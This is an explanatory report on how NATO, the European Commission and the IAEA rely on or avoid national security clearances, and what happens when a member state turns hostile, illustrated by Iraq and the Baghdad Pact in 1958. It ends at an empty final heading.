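# National security clearances in international organizations, and what happens when a member state turns hostile

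## What a security clearance is and why international bodies borrow them

A security clearance is a government's formal decision to trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Governments clear their own officials, soldiers and contractors before letting them see war plans, intelligence reports or weapon designs. International organizations that hold such material need cleared staff too. At NATO and the European Union, a staff member's own government, rather than the organization, investigates the person and decides whether to grant clearance. It then informs the organization, which acts on that decision. Some other bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, work differently. A joint international project to build advanced AI would have to choose one of these arrangements or invent another.

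Borrowing a clearance makes sense as long as the government behind it stays on the organization's side. Iraq's government did not stay on the side of the Baghdad Pact, an anti-Communist alliance that Iraq, Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and Britain had formed in 1955 with American support and headquarters in Baghdad. Antony Hornyold, then a junior diplomat at the British embassy, recalls in History Today's *Iraq's Revolution* that the Pact's staff included defence and economic experts as well as diplomats. On 14 July 1958 a group of army officers took the city and killed the king. That night the American embassy assessed the coup as "strongly anti-western, pro-Nasser" in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iraq to the Department of State* (1958). Nasser was the Egyptian president who led the Arab nationalist camp. The new Iraqi prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, turned to Moscow,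 and trade and development agreements soon followed.

Yet Iraq stayed in the alliance on paper for another eight months, until it formally left in March 1959. *Bagdad Pact Meeting* (1959), a wire report published in late January in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, described Iraq as "a passive member" that had told its partners nothing of its intentions since the coup. Morris Draper, an American who served on the Pact's secretariat, said in an oral history from ADST, a collection of American diplomats' recollections, that the other governments chose to keep the alliance going without Iraq and re-establish its headquarters in Ankara. Encyclopaedia Iranica attributes the secretariat's move to Iraq's withdrawal.

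Neither Hornyold nor Draper describes how the Pact vetted its staff. If it followed NATO's practice, an Iraqi economist on the secretariat would have held a certificate from Baghdad. On 13 July that certificate would have meant that a friendly government had looked into the economist's past and found nothing alarming. Two days later it would still have been valid, but Qasim's government would have held the file behind it, and the economist's family would have been living under Qasim's police. The new rulers could have withdrawn the clearance from an economist they thought too fond of the British, or cleared somebody else to take the post and report home. The other four members would have had no file of their own to consult. A hostile turn is a change like this one, after which a member's government works against the body or its other members, whether or not it formally leaves.

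### Classified information and who may see it

Classified information is information that someone in authority has marked as needing protection from disclosure. The definition in the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, a 1997 treaty that Latvia officially publishes online at Likumi.lv, covers "knowledge that can be communicated in any form" as well as machinery, weapons and removable computer storage.

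NATO's four classification levels, from lowest to highest, are NATO Restricted, NATO Confidential, NATO Secret and COSMIC Top Secret. COSMIC is an old NATO marking now used only for the top level. The originator of a document chooses its level by how much damage a leak would do. NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, the alliance's archival history of its early security rules, records that the Norwegian delegation pressed to abolish the Restricted level in January 1955. The delegation argued that the level's definition and rules were so vague that they might lead to confusion, but withdrew the motion when other delegations opposed it. The level still exists, and under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) a person needs no clearance to see Restricted papers, only a briefing, a signed acknowledgement and a work reason. Clearance is compulsory from Confidential upward.

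A clearance does not by itself give access to any particular file. NATO also applies need-to-know, the rule that a cleared person sees only what the job requires. Under the 1974 revision of NATO's rulebook, *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, nobody gains access "solely by virtue of rank or appointment or security clearance". In an international body, a security official in a national capital decides whether a person is fit to hold secrets at all, and a manager inside the organization decides which ones the person's work requires.

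### What an investigation looks for

Vetting is the investigation and judgement behind a clearance, including later rechecks. NATO sets minimum standards for it. For Confidential and Secret clearances, the national authority reviews the applicant's last five years, or the time since their eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. The applicant fills in a questionnaire. The authority verifies identity and citizenship, assesses whether former residence or past associations could expose the applicant to foreign pressure, and searches national security and criminal records.

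A Top Secret clearance requires a more extensive investigation, covering ten years, or seven if the authority conducts interviews. Investigators check the applicant's finances for serious debt and unexplained money, and look into education, past jobs and military service. They interview the applicant, especially if they have found damaging information, and people who can give an unbiased account of the applicant's character.

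An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance. NATO lists fourteen things to weigh. Some concern wrongdoing, such as espionage, terrorism, criminal convictions or breaches of security rules. Others concern weakness more than guilt, such as alcohol, drugs, debts, illness that impairs judgement, conduct that invites blackmail, or relatives whom a foreign intelligence service could threaten. Lying on the form is a separate item. There is no scoring system or threshold, and the directive allows that debts or a vulnerable spouse may be no reason to refuse someone whose loyalty and reliability are otherwise beyond dispute. Two honest adjudicators could therefore read the same file and disagree. Adjudicators in different countries may also have different information to assess, because much of the procedure is subject to national law.

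The word "loyalty" poses a harder problem, because the fourteen elements treat loyalty to one's own state and loyalty to the alliance as the same thing, which in normal times they nearly are. The dangers they list come from foreign intelligence services, subversive organizations and nations that may threaten NATO, rather than from the person's own state. The NATO rules of 1974 called for particularly close scrutiny of people with connections to nationals of Communist countries. When a state grants a clearance to a dual national, it has to satisfy itself that there is no conflict of loyalty, and the obvious worry is the person's other nationality.

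Some of these criteria stop working when a member state turns hostile, because the drafters wrote them for governments that share an adversary. Contact with representatives of a threatening foreign nation counts against an applicant, unless the contact was "authorised in the course of official duty". That exception covers an official who meets a hostile service on the orders of a government that has changed sides. Pressure from a foreign intelligence service also counts against an applicant, but the adjudicator in the capital is unlikely to think of the country's own service as foreign.

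### Why the person's own state does the vetting

The simplest reason international bodies borrow clearances is that states hold the records. Police registers, tax returns, military files and security service card indexes are kept in national archives under national law. An international organization can ask an applicant for a list of past addresses and employers, but it has no police register to check the list against. It would have to request that information from the government whose judgement it wanted to replace.

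States also have legal powers that organizations lack. A government can pass laws that oblige people to answer questions, and can punish those who lie or later leak. NATO has no criminal code and no court to try a spy in, so it relies on national law. Its 1974 rules required that people be briefed, before they saw Top Secret material, on the consequences of a leak under their own nation's law or executive orders. Two colleagues of different nationalities who leaked the same document could therefore face quite different penalties.

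A security service also does not want to show foreigners its files on its own citizens, because they may reveal an informant or a wiretap. NATO's written rules accepted this. A member state that learned something troubling about one of its nationals at NATO could tell the organization's security staff, "in so far as national security permits", or it could withdraw the clearance and report only the withdrawal. In the second case, NATO might not learn why. The rule protects sources, but it also lets a government withdraw a clearance for a bad reason without disclosing it.

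A state's advantage in records on its own citizens shrinks when they live abroad for a long time. International civil servants may spend whole careers abroad, and a ministry in Lisbon knows little about how someone has lived in Brussels for fifteen years. To help fill this gap, NATO lets national authorities request checks in countries where the person has lived or worked, including the host state (the country where the international body has its premises). For people who serve abroad through more than one renewal of a Top Secret clearance, it advises authorities to consider a fuller investigation with interviews. The clearing state (the state that issued the clearance) depends on other governments for much of the evidence about such a person, but makes the decision alone.

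### How NATO came to rely on its members

In December 1949 NATO's Standing Group, a military body, proposed a common security system, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approved it on 6 January 1950. According to NATO's archival history, the member countries' chiefs of staff signed the security agreement that came with it, except in Iceland, which had no chief of staff. Each country agreed to respect the others' classification markings and to pass nothing to outside nations without the originator's consent.

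Experience over the next two years exposed weaknesses in the regulations of certain members and of NATO's own agencies, and NATO revised its security system under the reference D.C. 2/7. Sources disagree on when the revision was approved. According to the archival history, the Council's deputies approved it on 19 March 1952 and the system came into force on 8 April. The text on Likumi.lv dates the Council's approval of the security agreement in D.C. 2/7 to 19 April, after the revised system had already taken effect, so March is probably right.

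The governments did not all vet people the same way then. Britain preferred to check names against existing records and resisted American calls for active background investigations. It gave way in 1952, a year after the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean defected to the Soviet Union, at a time when it wanted American information on nuclear weapons.

Later in 1952 NATO created a Security Committee, on which every member had a seat, and a small Security Bureau to carry out its policy. The Bureau's first head, J. Brunet, was an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and started work in April 1953. His office was responsible for examining how NATO's civil agencies handled classified papers and how national civil agencies handled COSMIC ones. In 1954 the committee took up the clearance of NATO's International Staff.

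A thorough rewrite of the rulebook, C-M(55)15, came before the Council on 2 March 1955 and took effect a month later. It contained "basic principles and minimum standards" for security in the member states as well as detailed procedures for NATO documents. On adopting it, the Council recorded that the text did not give the Security Bureau "an executive or other authority within national systems". The members would accept a common standard and let the Bureau inspect their registries, but would not take orders from it. By the 1974 revision, NATO's rules were explicit that each nation cleared its own nationals and, on request, gave NATO a completed certificate for each of them.

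The 1997 treaty gave the arrangement a firmer legal basis. Under the text on Likumi.lv, each party must set up a national security authority, the government office that issues, renews and withdraws clearances for the country's nationals. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense has that role for NATO matters, according to the US Navy's *NATO/ATOMAL Security Briefing*. Each party must also ensure that its nationals are cleared before they take up duties that may bring them into contact with information classified Confidential or above. Clearance depends on whether a person can have access "without constituting an unacceptable risk to security". The parties agree to assist each other's investigations on request.

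The treaty entered into force on 16 August 1998, according to the State Department's record of the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, and new members of the alliance have joined it since. Sweden deposited its accession on 3 July 2024, and the treaty took effect for Sweden thirty days later, according to the Swedish foreign ministry's edition, *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (Utrikesdepartementet, 2024).

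A party can leave by giving one year's written notice, but this does not cancel existing obligations. The agreement's nine articles contain no procedure for suspending a party that the others no longer trust. They also do not let NATO or another member open a clearance file or repeat an investigation.

### Four ways the reliance can fail

An organization that admits somebody on a clearing state's word is trusting two parties, the person and the state, and the state's investigation covers only the person. The reliance can fail in four ways:

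1. The clearing state makes a mistake, or a hostile service infiltrates its national security authority, and the state vouches for somebody it should have refused.
2. The government withdraws clearances for its own political ends, and the organization may lose the use of staff who have done nothing wrong.
3. The government makes a hostile turn but remains a member, and goes on issuing formally valid clearances to people who may now be working against the organization.
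4. The state leaves, and the organization has to decide what to do about employees whose clearances came from a government that no longer belongs to it.

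## How a national clearance becomes access at NATO and in the EU

The current rules for NATO staff are in the Directive on Personnel Security. NATO's Security Committee approved its eighth revision on 4 November 2020. Member states and NATO bodies must follow the directive, which supplements C-M(2002)49-REV1, the current edition of NATO's security rulebook. Suppose the civilian staff at NATO headquarters in Brussels want to hire a British economist for a job that involves NATO Secret papers on defence spending.

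### The request and the investigation

The process begins when managers in the hiring unit help decide whether a post needs a clearance and at what level, because NATO considers them generally the best judges of that. They must reconsider the level whenever the post changes hands or the holder's clearance comes up for renewal. They cannot ask for the highest level just to be safe. Britain, for example, refuses to vet anyone to a higher level than the role requires, according to the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021).

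NATO's security office then asks the British authorities whether the economist has a clearance. The standard one-page request form lists the person's name, date and place of birth, nationality, the clearance level required, the reason for the request, the name of the security officer and, optionally, a passport number. If the economist already holds a valid clearance from an earlier job, for example at the Ministry of Defence, the British authorities may be able to transfer it to the new employer without investigating again.

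If there is no clearance to transfer, Britain has to start an investigation under its own procedure. NATO's security officer files an application through an account on the British government's vetting platform. The economist cannot apply personally, because United Kingdom Security Vetting's *International Personnel Security Clearances* rules out both individual and speculative applications. The economist then receives a link to the questionnaire and must submit it within 30 days, or the application lapses. The NATO directive requires national authorities to investigate with the applicant's knowledge and consent, as far as national law allows.

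For NATO Secret, investigators verify the economist's identity and search security and police records for the last five years. For COSMIC Top Secret, they would go back ten years, or seven if they also held interviews. Britain requires an interview at the top level and expects applicants living abroad to come home for it, unless the recruiting department has a policy for interviewing people overseas.

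In December 2021 the UK government said the Security Check, which covers international material up to Secret, took one calendar month on average. Developed Vetting, which covers Top Secret, typically took three to six months. The government called both figures approximate minimums and warned of longer waits for people who had not lived in Britain for long enough. The NATO directive sets no deadline for a national authority to finish an investigation, but a supporting document, AC/35-D/1043, lists how far ahead employers should apply for renewals.

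A British vetting authority then decides whether to grant the clearance. Britain splits the work of a national security authority between several offices. The office called the National Security Authority, in the Cabinet Office, handles requests from international bodies but does not make clearance decisions and cannot overturn them. An economist who wanted to contest a refusal would have to go to the vetting authority that issued it. The directive gives NATO no role in that dispute.

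### What NATO receives

If the decision is favourable, London sends NATO a confirmation, the short notice by which a clearing state tells an international body that a person is cleared. NATO's template, also one page long, contains:

- the person's surname, forenames, date and place of birth, and nationality
- the government that granted the clearance
- the highest level of information the person may see, with any special category such as ATOMAL, the marking for American and British nuclear information released to NATO
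- a space for remarks
- the latest date on which the confirmation expires
- the name, telephone number and email address of the confirming authority
- the date and, for countries that use them, a signature or stamp.

The printed text declares the person "suitable to be entrusted with information classified up to and including" the stated level. The form has no box for what the investigators found. A security officer in Brussels cannot tell from it whether the economist has debts that the adjudicator decided to overlook, or a spouse with relatives in Moscow. It also doesn't show whether the investigators had trouble covering some of the economist's years abroad, or whether the adjudicator had weeks of doubt before approving the case. London could put a warning under "remarks", but the directive does not require it to. NATO itself only has to record the clearance's level, date and validity.

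The directive has stricter rules for ensuring that the form is genuine. The national authority must send it through official channels, and the person concerned may carry it by hand only in exceptional circumstances. If the economist does not start work within twelve months of receiving a new clearance, or later spends twelve months outside both NATO and government service, NATO must ask London whether the clearance is still valid.

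Before opening any Secret file, the economist must still have a need-to-know, attend a security briefing, and acknowledge the duties that come with access, either in writing or by an equivalent method that prevents later denial.

### Which decisions belong to NATO

The heads of NATO's civil and military bodies authorise access to NATO information within their own organizations and must keep reviewing whether their staff should have it. They can narrow the economist's access without asking the British government. Under the directive, they should also watch for insider threats, meaning deliberate or careless harm by people with legitimate access. The directive recommends controls on sensitive rooms and computer systems, attention by managers to troubling behaviour, and compulsory reporting of changes in personal circumstances, particularly by people cleared to the highest level.

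Only the national authority, however, can grant, refuse or revoke the clearance itself. If the security office in Brussels hears that the economist has run up large gambling debts, it must report them to the British authorities, who decide whether the clearance should stand. British officials depend heavily on such reports, because the UK government's guidance describes a clearance as an assessment of the person at the time of vetting and leaves later monitoring to the employer and the local security office. They may hear nothing about the economist for years unless somebody in Brussels writes to them.

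If London suspends or revokes the clearance, it must tell the economist's employer immediately, and the employer must deny the economist access to NATO classified information. The employer must also inform everyone who received a confirmation. NATO's directive includes no step for the employer to ask for reasons or hear the economist's side before it acts.

The NATO Office of Security, which grew out of the small Security Bureau of 1953, inspects member states' systems for protecting NATO information rather than individual clearance decisions. Under the personnel directive, its main practical role is to receive periodic records of people whom NATO bodies have admitted under certain exceptions. Neither the directive nor the 1997 treaty gives NATO a way to reopen an individual case. Even if an inspector found that a country's vetting fell short of the common minimum, that country would still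 be the only authority able to clear its citizens for NATO posts.

Some people need no clearance. Each member state's law determines whether its head of government, ministers, members of parliament and judges may see NATO information, and NATO requires only that they be briefed and have a need to know. A new defence minister may therefore read NATO secrets after an election without being vetted, but the minister's private secretary must first get a clearance.

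### Clearances for other countries' nationals

A national authority investigates its own nationals and, where its law permits, other people within its jurisdiction. The industrial rules also let one NATO state clear a citizen of another for work on classified contracts. Britain will consider clearing foreign employees of a UK-based contractor with a classified NATO contract if they have lived in Britain continuously for the past five years. So a Dutch engineer at a factory in Bristol could work on NATO secrets with a British clearance, but would normally need a Dutch one for a staff job at NATO headquarters.

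After the engineer has lived in Bristol for five years, most of the evidence about them is in Britain, where a British investigator can reach it more easily than a Dutch one. The arrangement still involves a government with access to records and the power to prosecute.

The rules for citizens of non-NATO countries who serve in a member's armed forces or government reflect the same concern. An Australian officer fully integrated into the British navy, for example, may see NATO information needed for a particular NATO operation or programme. Britain must first confirm that it would share its own secrets of that kind with Australia, that the officer has passed vetting as rigorous as a NATO national's, and that British courts could hold the officer to account for mishandling the material. Even then, the officer may not see ATOMAL information. NATO makes a simpler concession to Canada by treating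 its permanent residents as NATO nationals.

### Renewal, on time or late

A clearance may last at most ten years for NATO Confidential or NATO Secret and at most seven for COSMIC Top Secret, though a country may set shorter periods. A country that uses the full ten years could go that long without having to review a person's case again, unless somebody reported a problem.

NATO's security office starts renewing the economist's clearance before it expires. The economist fills in a new questionnaire, and the office compares the answers with its own personnel and security records. It sends the results to London with an account of the economist's conduct on security matters over the whole period. London may add checks in Belgium and other NATO countries where the economist has lived, and a detailed review at the top level should include interviews with at least two people who know the economist.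 NATO contributes far more evidence to a renewal than to a first clearance, but again receives only a one-page confirmation.

National authorities are sometimes slow to renew clearances. If a clearance expires before the authority has decided, the directive requires the NATO body to ask it to extend the old clearance or issue an interim one, if national law allows either. The NATO body may also, at its own risk, let the person go on working with classified papers, provided the authority has confirmed that the renewal is still in progress. It must then check with the authority and review the decision every six months. The directive sets no limit on the number of reviews, so a person could work for years on an expired clearance as long as the authority kept confirming that the renewal was in progress. If the authority stopped replying, the NATO body would have no basis for continuing the person's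 access.

### Access before vetting is complete

Several other exceptions let people see NATO information without the full clearance that their work would normally require.

| Exception | Who decides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Interim or temporary clearance | The clearing state, if its law provides for one | A first investigation or renewal is under way, and the national authority sees no apparent risk |
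| Provisional appointment to a post needing a higher clearance | The NATO body | The person has a current lower clearance, the application for the higher one is under way, and checks show no serious or repeated security breaches |
| One-time access to information one level higher | A one-star general or civilian equivalent, after coordinating with the security authorities | A supervisor justifies the need in writing; access covers specific items only; a need lasting more than six months requires a higher clearance |
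| Translators and interpreters without a suitable clearance | The head of a headquarters division or NATO body | The work requires a mother-tongue speaker; access covers specific items only, which may be as high as COSMIC Top Secret |
| Emergency access | A member state or the head of a NATO body | War, rising international tension, a contingency operation or a peacetime emergency; access is absolutely necessary, and there are no reasonable doubts about the person's loyalty |

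Most of these exceptions shorten the wait for a clearing state's decision or extend a decision it has already made. Emergency access and the rule for interpreters, however, let an official of an international body give access to someone whom no government has cleared, and the interpreter need not come from a NATO country. Both require a written record of what the person was allowed to see. In an emergency, NATO tries to limit Top Secret material to people who already have access to national Top Secret or NATO Secret information.

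The emergency rule refers to people who lack the necessary clearance, and it does not exclude those whose government has investigated them and refused it. In an ordinary case, a refusal would raise the reasonable doubt that rules out emergency access, and after a revocation the employing body has a separate duty to exclude the person. Still, in a crisis, the head of a NATO body who was convinced that a refusal had no honest basis could argue that the wording permits access. That would be a bold reading, and it would not help an organization operate day to day.

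### The European Commission's second decision

The European Commission, the EU's executive, relies on national investigations as NATO does, but also makes its own formal decision. Its rules are in the chapter *Personnel Security* of Decision 2015/444. The national authority gives an assurance that it knows nothing adverse about a person. The Commission's Security Authority then decides whether to grant an access authorisation, the document that gives the person access to EU classified information. The EU's four classification levels match NATO's, and the requirement also starts at Confidential.

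Suppose an Estonian lawyer is about to join a Commission department that works with EU Secret files. The department's local security officer informs the Security Authority, the only office in the Commission that may deal with national authorities about clearances. The Security Authority sends the lawyer the questionnaire of the member state "under whose nationality the individual has been appointed". For a dual national, the nationality recorded at appointment determines which government investigates. The lawyer must consent in writing, and anyone who refuses cannot take a post that involves material at Confidential or above. The Commission forwards the completed questionnaire to the Estonian authorities, along with any relevant information it already has about the lawyer.

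Estonian investigators vet the lawyer under Estonian law and report their overall assessment. Under Article 11(5), the Commission *may* grant the authorisation, for up to five years, if the assessment is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the Commission must inform the lawyer, who may ask for a hearing. The Commission may also ask the Estonian authorities to explain as much as Estonian law allows. If they confirm the outcome, the Commission must refuse the authorisation.

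The Commission can therefore refuse access to a person Estonia has cleared, but it cannot overrule an Estonian refusal. This suits governments that put their secrets into a shared system, because nobody can gain access over the objections of their own country's security service. Another reason for the rule is that Estonia has the evidence, and the Commission has no investigators who could show that an Estonian finding was wrong.

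For the same reason, the Commission's power to refuse is weaker in practice than on paper. A security officer who sees only a favourable overall assessment has little ground for rejecting it. The Commission may know something about a person who already works there, such as a history of leaving documents in unlocked offices, but it knows very little about a new recruit. The rules hardly allow it to refuse national experts lent by their governments. Such an expert presents a valid national clearance, and the Security Authority "will grant" an authorisation at the equivalent level for up to the length of the assignment. Commissioners, like ministers at NATO, have access because of their office and need only a briefing.

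Withdrawal follows the same pattern as refusal. If Estonia withdraws its assurance after the lawyer has started work, the Commission may ask why, and Estonia may answer as far as its law permits. If Estonia confirms the adverse information, the Commission must withdraw the authorisation and move the lawyer out of any post that gives access to EU secrets. The authority that confirms the information is the same one that made the original finding, so the query gives Estonia a chance to correct a mistake, but nobody else reviews the finding. The lawyer can ask the Commission for a hearing and can appeal against its decision under the EU's staff rules, but must challenge the investigation itself through whatever appeal Estonian law provides.

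The Commission has less freedom than NATO to wait for a slow government. It normally reviews authorisations every five years. If the national authority reports nothing adverse within two months of a renewal request, the Commission may extend the old authorisation by up to twelve months. If the authority still has not given an opinion when the extension ends, the Commission must move the person to duties that require no authorisation. A national authority can therefore end someone's access in the EU by leaving the request unanswered.

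New staff who cannot wait for a full investigation may receive a temporary authorisation after preliminary checks. The Commission must consult the national authority first, but the rule does not expressly require that authority's consent. The limits are much tighter than those in NATO's emergency rule. A temporary authorisation covers one specific function, lasts no more than six months and never extends to Top Secret.

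The Commission also accepts a valid authorisation granted by another EU institution or agency, and the new employer informs the national authority of the move. If the lawyer moved to the Commission from the Council, where ministers of the member governments meet, Estonia would not have to investigate again until the authorisation was due for renewal.

### A new EU regulation still in draft

In 2022 the Commission proposed a single information security regulation for all EU institutions and agencies. It had not become law by 5 June 2026, when the legislative tracker BILL's *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union* listed it as awaiting the European Parliament's first-reading position. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a revised draft of the section on computer systems,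 was due to go before the Council's Security Committee on 29 June.

The original proposal, in the text on the Austrian Parliament's website, would leave the two decisions in place. A person would need both a security clearance and an authorisation to see anything at Confidential or above. The institutions would "take into account" the person's loyalty and reliability as determined by the person's own member state. That state could still keep the person out by refusing a clearance, because the clearance remains a separate condition, although "take into account", read alone, might suggest that an institution could disregard the state's finding.

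Article 23(3) would allow EU institutions to accept clearances from non-EU countries, and from international organizations, that have an information security agreement with the EU. The Commission's present rules for its own staff rely on member states alone. Under the change, an institution could employ somebody on the basis of a Norwegian clearance, for example. Article 23 leaves unclear whether an institution could also use a foreign clearance to get round a refusal by the person's own government. The clause on international organizations is harder to apply to NATO, because NATO passes on its members' clearances and issues none itself.

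This wording may change. Between May and December 2025, the personnel security section of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) went through at least five drafts, all of them restricted. The Council is also rewriting its separate rules for its own classified information. Its Security Committee endorsed a final text in November 2025, but the public version of the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025) omits the entire text of the new rules.

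## How the IAEA and other inspection bodies check their staff

The IAEA does not ask governments to clear its staff. Its published conditions of appointment do not include a national security clearance, and its own recruitment checks are much lighter than a NATO government's. The agency relies instead on an oath, secrecy rules and limits on what each employee can see. States under inspection can also refuse particular inspectors.

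The agency has good reason to do without national clearances. It employs about 2,560 people from over 125 countries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*. The IAEA has to keep each member's secrets from the other members, which include India and Pakistan, and Iran and Israel, whereas NATO tries to keep its members' secrets from outsiders. If a Pakistani engineer joined the inspectorate, a certificate of loyalty from the Pakistani government would not reassure India, and might even worry it more, because that is one of the governments from which India most wants to hide its reactor drawings.

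### What the recruiters check

IAEA recruiters verify applicants' degrees and employment history, according to the agency's online applicant guide *Professional staff*. They accept only degrees from accredited or officially recognized institutions. They also check references for candidates under closer consideration, but will not contact a current employer if the applicant objects.

Every offer also depends on a medical examination. This "medical clearance" is the only clearance listed among the requirements in the IAEA's 2015 recruitment brochure. The agency's inspection system, known as safeguards, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Operations Associate (G6)* (2025), an advertisement for a support post in the safeguards department, makes appointment conditional on a satisfactory medical report and does not mention a security check.

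NATO routinely sends recruits' names to the national authorities. The IAEA's privacy notice, *Information on the processing of personal data for applicants*, would not allow this. It commits the agency not to share applicants' data without their permission with any outside organization except contractors who help with recruitment. A government may still vet its own nationals before lending them to the agency, and the agency may make unpublished checks for a few posts, but neither would amount to NATO's system of routine referral.

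These checks can expose an invented doctorate or an undisclosed dismissal. They are unlikely to reveal gambling debts, or a brother in prison whom a security service could use as leverage. They offer no protection against an intelligence service that recruits a nuclear engineer with a genuine career. References are weaker evidence here than in most professions because so many nuclear experts have worked for the state. For example, one safeguards evaluator profiled in the IAEA's brochure used to work for the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority. A recruiter who asks such an authority for a reference is still relying on the applicant's government, but without the investigation that a clearance would have required.

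Governments also influence recruitment in other ways. The IAEA sends vacancy notices to national atomic energy commissions and foreign ministries, and some member states pay for young nationals to work there as junior officers. The Director General appoints staff and must put competence and integrity first, but must also consider members' contributions and a wide geographical spread.

The IAEA can dismiss a staff member if it later finds that they deliberately concealed a fact that would have ruled them out. *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) required a special advisory board to consider such a case before the dismissal took effect. This is more protection than NATO's personnel directive gives someone whose government revokes their clearance. However, the IAEA must first discover the concealed fact, and it has no equivalent of the clearing state's periodic reinvestigation.

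Professional staff at the IAEA normally leave after seven years at most, so a foreign intelligence service that recruits an inspector in the third year can expect to use them for about four years. But the policy is also meant to let member states "benefit from the return of their nationals" with the expertise they have gained. An inspector who expects to go home to a job in a government laboratory has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that government.

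### The oath and the duty of secrecy

IAEA staff swear to act "with the interests of the Agency only in view" and to take no instructions from any government. The 1975 regulations did not require them to give up their "national sentiments", but barred them from accepting honours, gifts or pay from governments without the Director General's approval, and from any political activity except voting.

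The oath helps honest staff refuse requests from governments. An official who gets a call from the embassy can point to a rule that the caller's own government has accepted as a member. The oath also makes taking outside instructions a disciplinary offence, so the Director General does not have to prove that any secret got out. It cannot detect spies, since they would take it without hesitation.

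A separate rule forbids IAEA staff to tell any person or government what they have learned through their position, unless their duties require it or the Director General agrees. The rule still applies after they leave the agency. The board amended the regulations in 2002, according to the IAEA's *The Staff Regulations of the Agency*, but did not change the wording of this rule.

The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021* (2021) contains a long complaint from Iran. By Iran's account, departing staff must affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise never to disclose what they know. Iran thought the agency did little to enforce these commitments. Iran had complained repeatedly about one former deputy director general and wanted an investigation.

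Enforcement of confidentiality rules is weak, and governments knew this when they negotiated the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. The protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information about a state's nuclear work and access to more places. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the argument through the committee's records. Brazil pointed out how hard it would be to prosecute inspectors who broke confidentiality after leaving. Germany proposed that every member state should treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws, but the final text left this out. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information, including procedures for breaches, but leaves the agency's secretariat and board to decide who should act and how.

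Germany's proposal would have brought the IAEA closer to NATO's system, which relies on members' courts to punish leaks. It would have helped against inspectors who sold secrets to a newspaper or company, but much less against those who passed secrets to their own government at its request, because that same government would be responsible for prosecuting them.

### Limits on what an inspector can learn

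The IAEA's more dependable protection is to keep information from people who do not need it, however loyal they seem. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows the standard form, the agency may request only the minimum information it needs. It may pass specific information only to its board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, and only to the extent that its work under the agreement requires. Similarly, under an older set of rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), staff may share a confidential finding only with the Director General and with colleagues whom the Director General has authorised.

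NATO also applies need-to-know, but only to people who have already passed vetting. The IAEA has to rely mostly on need-to-know alone, so its rules also let states withhold information from the agency. A state can keep its most sensitive design drawings on its own territory and have inspectors examine them there. Under the Additional Protocol it can also ask for managed access, which lets inspectors visit a site without seeing certain things. The permitted grounds are preventing the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, meeting safety or physical protection requirements, and protecting commercial secrets. During the negotiations, Germany gave the example of site maps that should not leave the premises. The committee decided against including "classified information" as a ground because a government can classify anything it chooses.

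Under managed access, the state decides what counts as commercially sensitive, but it may not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. Rosenthal and colleagues interpret the record to mean that the IAEA decides what is necessary. The arrangement works because an inspector can often establish what the IAEA needs to know, such as whether a hall contains undeclared centrifuges, without learning how the centrifuges work, which leaves a disloyal inspector with little sensitive information to take home.

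The IAEA's safeguards department has its own security staff. The job advertisement *Safeguards Security Officer (SG Information Management Section)(P3)* lists duties that include training new staff, testing colleagues' security awareness and helping to handle incidents. States increasingly send their declarations through a secure online portal, which 127 had joined by the end of June 2025.

An inspector who answers to a government could deliberately overlook evidence as well as leak information, and secrecy rules would not prevent that. The IAEA's 2025 report on safeguards describes several practices that would make overlooking evidence harder. Cameras, seals and radiation sensors record what happens at a site between visits, and some send their data straight to headquarters. Committees drawn from several departments review the evaluation of each state, and every year separate teams re-examine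 a selection of these evaluations. Samples go to a network of 26 laboratories in countries that include China, Russia and the United States, and the agency runs comparison exercises to test whether the laboratories get the same results. The IAEA presents these practices as quality control, but they also mean that a corrupt inspector would have to make a false report agree with the camera footage and the samples, and get it past colleagues from countries with no reason to protect the same government.

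### The right to refuse an inspector

Unlike NATO, the IAEA gives the government whose secrets are at risk a say in who inspects it. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency must get a state's consent before it designates an inspector for that state. The Director General submits the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state may object immediately or at any later time. If it objects, the agency must propose somebody else. States that have adopted the Additional Protocol have three months to reject a name, after which the inspector counts as accepted.

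India can therefore turn away the Pakistani engineer without proving anything, and can act on intelligence that it would never show to the IAEA. The right to refuse inspectors is the only safeguard in the system that uses what states know about each other's agents. However, it covers only inspectors who visit the country and does not determine who reads the country's file in Vienna.

A state with something to hide can also misuse the right by rejecting inspectors because they are good at their jobs. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) treats such refusals as retribution and part of a wider cover-up. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's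 board. The board can put pressure on the state but cannot force it to admit a particular inspector.

### The documents that reached Iran

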